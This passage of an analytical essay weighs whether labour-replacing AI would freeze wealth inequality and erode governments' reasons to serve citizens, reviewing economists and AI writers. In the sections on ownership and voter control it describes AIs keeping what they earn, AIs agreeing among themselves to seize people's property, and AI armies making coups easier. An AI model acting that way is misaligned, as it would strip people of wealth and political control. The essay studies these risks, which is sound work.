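They illustrate that level, without forecasting it, with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their American data show why they chose such a high figure. Income before redistribution has a Gini of 0.42, and wealth has one of 0.75. If wages vanished and all wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to an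 automated economy, while the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%. The Gini for shares alone is above 0.9.

They don't expect the last two conditions to hold. Rich people tend to save more, and they can also earn more, because some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Small differences of this kind compound. If one fortune is larger than another by a ratio R but grows more slowly, the smaller one catches up after

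t = ln(R) / ln[(1 + fast rate) / (1 + slow rate)]

years. Take $10 million growing at 7% a year and $1 billion growing at 5%. R is 100, and the smaller fortune overtakes after about 244 years, when each is worth roughly $148 trillion. If the returns were 70% and 50%, it would take 37 years. Swap the rates, so that the billionaire earns the 7%, and after 244 years the gap has widened from 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1.

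This refutes a strict reading of lock-in, in which the order of fortunes can never change. It is a much weaker objection to Laine's thesis, because the person who overtakes the billionaire started with $10 million and rose through patience or a willingness to take risks. Someone who starts with nothing will still have nothing at any rate of return. A basic income would let that person begin saving, but they would still start far behind.

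Today, new fortunes go largely to founders and early employees, who take a share of a young company's growth that would otherwise go to established investors. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn", and they expect it to disappear once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Apart from taxes and shocks, the main threat to family fortunes would then be reckless spending, which families could prevent with trusts or AI managers. This is the best support so far for Laine's claim that upstarts will lose, because it explains why the past turnover of fortunes is a poor guide to the future. The argument depends on AI doing the founder's whole job, including deciding what to build, and on people owning the AI.

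### Whether people would keep the capital at all

In May 2024, seven months before Laine's essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against the idea that ownership protects anyone. His example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. The new industries needed a lot of capital, yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had become minor players, often without any violence.

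Millidge gives several reasons why landed aristocrats lost ground to industrialists. The valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, and owning farmland didn't guarantee a stake in the factories. Aristocrats couldn't have invested in everything, because much of the growth came from small new firms that could expand out of their own profits. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged too little rent and the industrialists kept the difference. And the people who run a company usually know far more about it than its shareholders do, which limits the shareholders' control.

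Millidge expects AIs to take the role of the industrialists. If human owners lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth, the share halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, it halves in about seven. Faster growth makes each round shorter. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss because it applies to all the owners' wealth. If they lose only 1% of newly created wealth, and the economy doubles each round, their share halves in about 138 rounds. But Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half of new value, in which case their share shrinks quickly under either calculation.

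Christiano considered a similar objection in 2014. If owners keep losing wealth to lucky strangers, he answered, then being a lucky stranger is profitable, and in an automated economy the strangers are machines that owners can buy. The wealth therefore moves from some owners to others. This argument fails if some AIs act for themselves and keep what they earn, instead of being owned by people. Millidge wants to prevent such AIs and sees little commercial reason to build them, though he thinks some will appear in the long run anyway.

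The aristocrats are also an imperfect parallel. Millidge notes that they lost ground partly because landowners were plentiful while people who could build an industry were scarce. AI would make that skill abundant, which would favour owners unless the AIs keep the benefit for themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the debate assumes away the main problem. Replying to Trammell and Patel, he accepted that their conclusion follows from their premises, but listed the premises they had left unstated: that people remain the chief owners of capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by minds better than theirs, and that everyone respects property claims of unlimited size, up to whole galaxies, forever.

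He sees a dilemma over whether AIs should be allowed to own property. If they are not allowed to, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system will work badly. If they are, the best investors will be AIs, and they will end up with the capital even if nobody steals anything. He adds that if people lose their wealth too slowly, the AIs could agree to respect one another's property and seize people's, as has often happened to rich groups without power.

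In a LessWrong discussion, Alexander defended the view that property would survive. He argued that if AI companies succeed in making their systems obey written instructions, those instructions will probably resemble what an employer tells a good remote worker, including to obey the law. He also argued that the people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich and attached to the present order, and that nobody would have much time to replace it. Another participant objected that new elites have often used technological change to throw out the old ones. Alexander's argument seems sound, but he makes it conditional on AIs staying under human control, which Mowshowitz doubts.

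If Millidge or Mowshowitz is right, today's rich have no permanent advantage, and Laine is wrong about who stays on top. Ordinary people still wouldn't benefit, because they would have lost their leverage to AIs instead of to billionaires, and the new distribution might be just as fixed. Christiano had already worried that influence could shift to machines with alien values before its distribution became fixed. Laine's own worst case, in which competition gradually squeezes humanity out, is similar.

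Lock-in fails only if upheavals keep coming. One LessWrong commenter argued that they will, since Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all thought their power was permanent, and new technology has kept overturning such arrangements. This history is a good reason to avoid predicting that anything will last forever. But the people who gained from past upheavals were needed for their skills or their numbers, and labour-replacing AI would take away the value of both.

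## Whether governments would still serve their citizens

People who can't earn a living and own little capital would need someone to give them a share of what the machines produce, most likely their government. Laine argues that governments would have much less reason to do this than they have now:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have become rich and strong by having educated, prosperous and fairly free people, because they needed skilled workers, customers with money, and scientists and founders who could try new things.
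2. People could also withhold their support, for example by striking or by refusing to fight.
3. Labour-replacing AI would let a state be strong without skilled citizens, and it would make strikes and mutinies harmless.
4. Citizens would then have to rely on goodwill, habit and democratic institutions, without the self-interest that has supported all of these.

Besides self-interest, Laine credits the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. AI would make that help even more affordable, and he expects its effect on moral ideas to be complicated.

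A state run on AI would have less reason to help its citizens, but Laine thinks its incentives might still be better than a feudal lord's. The lord lived off his peasants' work, so he had a reason to take as much as they could give without dying, whereas the state would have nothing to take from its citizens. Laine thinks the danger is neglect, because a state that spends less on people can spend more on the AI that keeps it ahead of its rivals.

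How quickly that pressure builds depends on how much of its income a state spends on its citizens. Suppose two equally large economies earn 100% a year on their capital and reinvest whatever they don't spend on citizens. If the first spends 1% of its income on its citizens and the second spends nothing, the second takes about 138 years to become twice as large as the first. If the first spends 10%, it takes about 14 years. A very rich state could probably look after everyone for a small fraction of its income, so competition alone wouldn't soon force it to neglect them. Laine's claim is about the very long run, where even a small disadvantage compounds.

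### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Laine named their 2025 series after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In their account, powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A rentier state, which lives mainly on a resource such as oil, depends less on its people for money. Better schools would add little to its income, so it has little reason to build them.

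Drago and Laine expect governments to depend on revenue from AI companies as oil states depend on revenue from oil. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI and other companies rises towards such levels, they argue, the resource curse is beginning.

But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman built public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's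 circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's provide generous welfare because they face a credible threat of revolt. This weakens the idea that a state neglects people whenever it doesn't need their taxes, but it supports Laine's point about leverage, because Omanis got welfare by being able to threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

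Norway did well because it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil. Its national investment fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

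Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute even the average effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is also weak. Its government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and the World Bank passage they quote attributes the country's poverty to war and authoritarian rule.

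So good institutions can probably survive large revenues that owe little to citizens' work. But Norway still needed its citizens, who paid much of the other 70% of state revenue and staffed the oil rigs, the ministries and the army. No oil state has ever been able to do without its people, so the evidence is least useful for the case Laine cares about most. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them that AI wouldn't give them.

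Drago and Laine offer three groups of remedies:

- **Avert** catastrophes by building defences against engineered diseases, hacking and rogue AI, because a disaster would give governments an excuse to put AI under central control.
- **Diffuse** AI through tools that make workers more productive and, later, through AI agents that each work for one person and earn that person an income. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.
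- **Democratize** institutions with campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and courts and legislatures that work faster. Governments should also prepare a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays citizens directly.

They admit that tools for workers won't keep people employable forever, and hope mainly to gain time. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to steer technology so that labour stays permanently necessary. The two views are compatible, since even a few extra years would help if governments used them to set up the public fund.

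### Taxing the owners

Laine doubts that governments would redistribute much, because Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* finds few cases in which they did so without a disaster. He adds that it would be a bad time to propose taxing the owners of capital, because countries and companies racing to use AI would be courting them.

In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal over the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and that wars and taxes on large fortunes mattered less. If he is right, wealth can become more equal in peaceful societies, which is a good objection to Scheidel. But people paid for those homes and pensions out of their wages. Trammell and Patel point out that saving from wages is now the main way capital passes from one generation to the next, and that full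 automation would end it. Waldenström's history therefore gives little reason to expect the same result in a world without paid work.

Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he argues that voters reject wealth taxes today partly because capitalism drives growth, but that they might feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". To shrink fortunes' share of the economy, a tax would only have to push their return below the economy's growth rate. If the economy grew 30% a year and fortunes grew 25% after tax, each fortune's share would halve about every 18 years.

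Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should get easier, for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and this reason disappears once machines do both. People also tend to think income from inherited capital is less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital, with higher rates on large inheritances, along with payments to children who inherit little. They want to spread ownership of capital as well as the income from it, so that power stays spread out.

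Their tax would have the serious drawback of slowing growth, because it would discourage saving, and growth in an automated economy comes from reinvesting what capital earns. They think slower growth is worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

Owners could also move their capital abroad. They don't have to ship a factory anywhere, only build the next one in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. The low-tax country then holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after

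t = ln(1.5) / ln(1 + r)

years, where r is the rate of return. That is about 8.3 years at a return of 5%, but only about 0.6 of a year at 100%. Robot factories would make the move easier still, because they wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, and some could even operate at sea or in space, outside every tax authority's reach.

Governments can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small populations and therefore small economies. A haven full of robots could outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need most of the world's governments to cooperate, and they offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI would help by catching cheats and making promises binding. Governments could tax land and minerals without driving them abroad, but these earn too little of the world's income for such a tax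 to limit inequality much. The need for cooperation is a much bigger obstacle to Alexander's scenario than a lack of generosity among voters, since one country's voters can't set another country's taxes.

### Whether voters would keep control

A capital tax also requires that voters still control the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this control without a coup or any AI trying to seize power. States now depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and for officials and judges who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could replace people in all these roles.

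Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and citizens would find the results hard to understand or challenge. A government that could predict unrest might stop a protest before it put pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect each loss of human influence to make the next more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. The same political system would have to approve any capital tax.

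*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weak point. Chip factories and power grids depend on a functioning society, so a country whose institutions were failing might not be able to keep building better AI.

Christiano had raised a more basic objection before Laine wrote his essay, in reply to *The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier LessWrong post that makes nearly the same argument. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, and the post argues that once nobody needs workers, they would be living on the butcher's kindness. Christiano replied that states collect taxes by force and voters have formal power over the state, so neither relies on anyone's kindness. He added that by the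 post's standard, capitalists are already living on kindness, because almost all their wealth consists of legal title and an expectation that the police and courts will uphold it.

He didn't believe that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives 60% of income instead of none. He thought the practical task was to replace informal checks, such as a soldier's conscience, with formal ones that work on machines. If AI reliably did what the law required, formal power might become more dependable than it is now.

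Laine answered that institutions can survive for a while after the needs that created them are gone, but that people in power would gradually discover how much they could get away with. Another commenter argued that coups could be easier with an AI army because it wouldn't inform on its commander, whereas anyone planning a coup today has to recruit many people in secret, and some of them may talk.

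This last point is the most serious because it identifies a specific safeguard that would disappear. Christiano's formal checks could replace it, but someone would first have to build them into the machines. Alexander suggests that the White House ask AI companies to instruct their models to obey the US government over the company when the two conflict. That would protect the government from the companies, but the government could still use the models against voters.

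Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may give many people this destructive ability, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. With some imagination, a society could perhaps preserve enough of this power for ordinary people to demand a say, but not enough for them to wreck everything. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

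Kulveit has answered that people's share of useful force would fall towards zero along with their share of capital, so threats wouldn't work for long. The idea also conflicts with Drago and Laine's first remedy, which is to build defences against these same dangers. If a government managed to protect everyone from home-made plagues, citizens would lose the leverage that Trammell and Patel describe, yet few people would want that protection to fail.

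### People in other countries

A government that served its citizens well might still do little for anyone else. Laine argues that even the United States, which he considers the most humanist great power in history, would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. Rich countries would also have less reason to admit immigrants, since the main benefit of immigration is immigrants' work. He fears a worldwide caste system based on country of birth.

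Poor countries would also lose their best way of getting richer. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers whom modern equipment made far more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end when machines can run without workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. If one country had ten times as much capital per person as another and both grew at the same rate, the gap would remain ten to one.

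Oil and minerals could help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. Most poor countries can't count on this, because foreigners own many of their resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Most people couldn't rely on democratic institutions at home either. Laine thought the best protection people have is liberal democracy, which combines free elections with courts and legislatures that can restrain the government. He wrote that about 13% of the world's population lived in one. Democracy Without Borders put the share for 2024 at under 12%, using data from V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) put it at 7% at the end of 2025, with 28% of people living in closed autocracies.

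Much of the latest fall comes from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. It lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues found that its elections remained sound, but that its score for how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in one year.

All this happened while the American economy and army still depended on human labour. This supports Christiano's view that the need for workers isn't mainly what sustains a democracy, or at least shows that the need isn't enough to sustain one. But it isn't reassuring about AI, because the institutions he would rely on instead of labour are the ones that weakened.

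### First steps in 2026

Governments have taken small steps towards giving people a stake in capital. Under a law that the US Congress passed in 2025, the government offers every American child born from 2025 through 2028 $1,000 in an investment account, and families could start paying into the accounts in July 2026. The money goes into funds that hold shares in a wide range of American companies. This resembles the payments to children that Trammell and Patel recommend, but on a tiny scale. At about 3.6 million births a year, the government would contribute roughly $14 billion over four years, far less than 0.1% of the American stock market's value.

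*Position* (2026), a paper on the economic risks of AI, proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The tax would raise money from AI without making citizens owners. The argument for it is mostly about timing, since governments would have to pass it before they lost their reasons to care about the people it was meant to help. The paper relies too heavily on the oil comparison. It claims that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. But the point about timing holds even if the curse is only a possibility, because passing the law early would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

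Laine and Christiano would both expect voters to be able to win votes on such measures while companies still need workers, wages still supply much of the government's revenue, and people still staff the police and the army. Winning those votes now therefore wouldn't settle Laine's claim about states. The two disagree about what happens when a government loses a vote and no longer needs people's work or the taxes on their wages.
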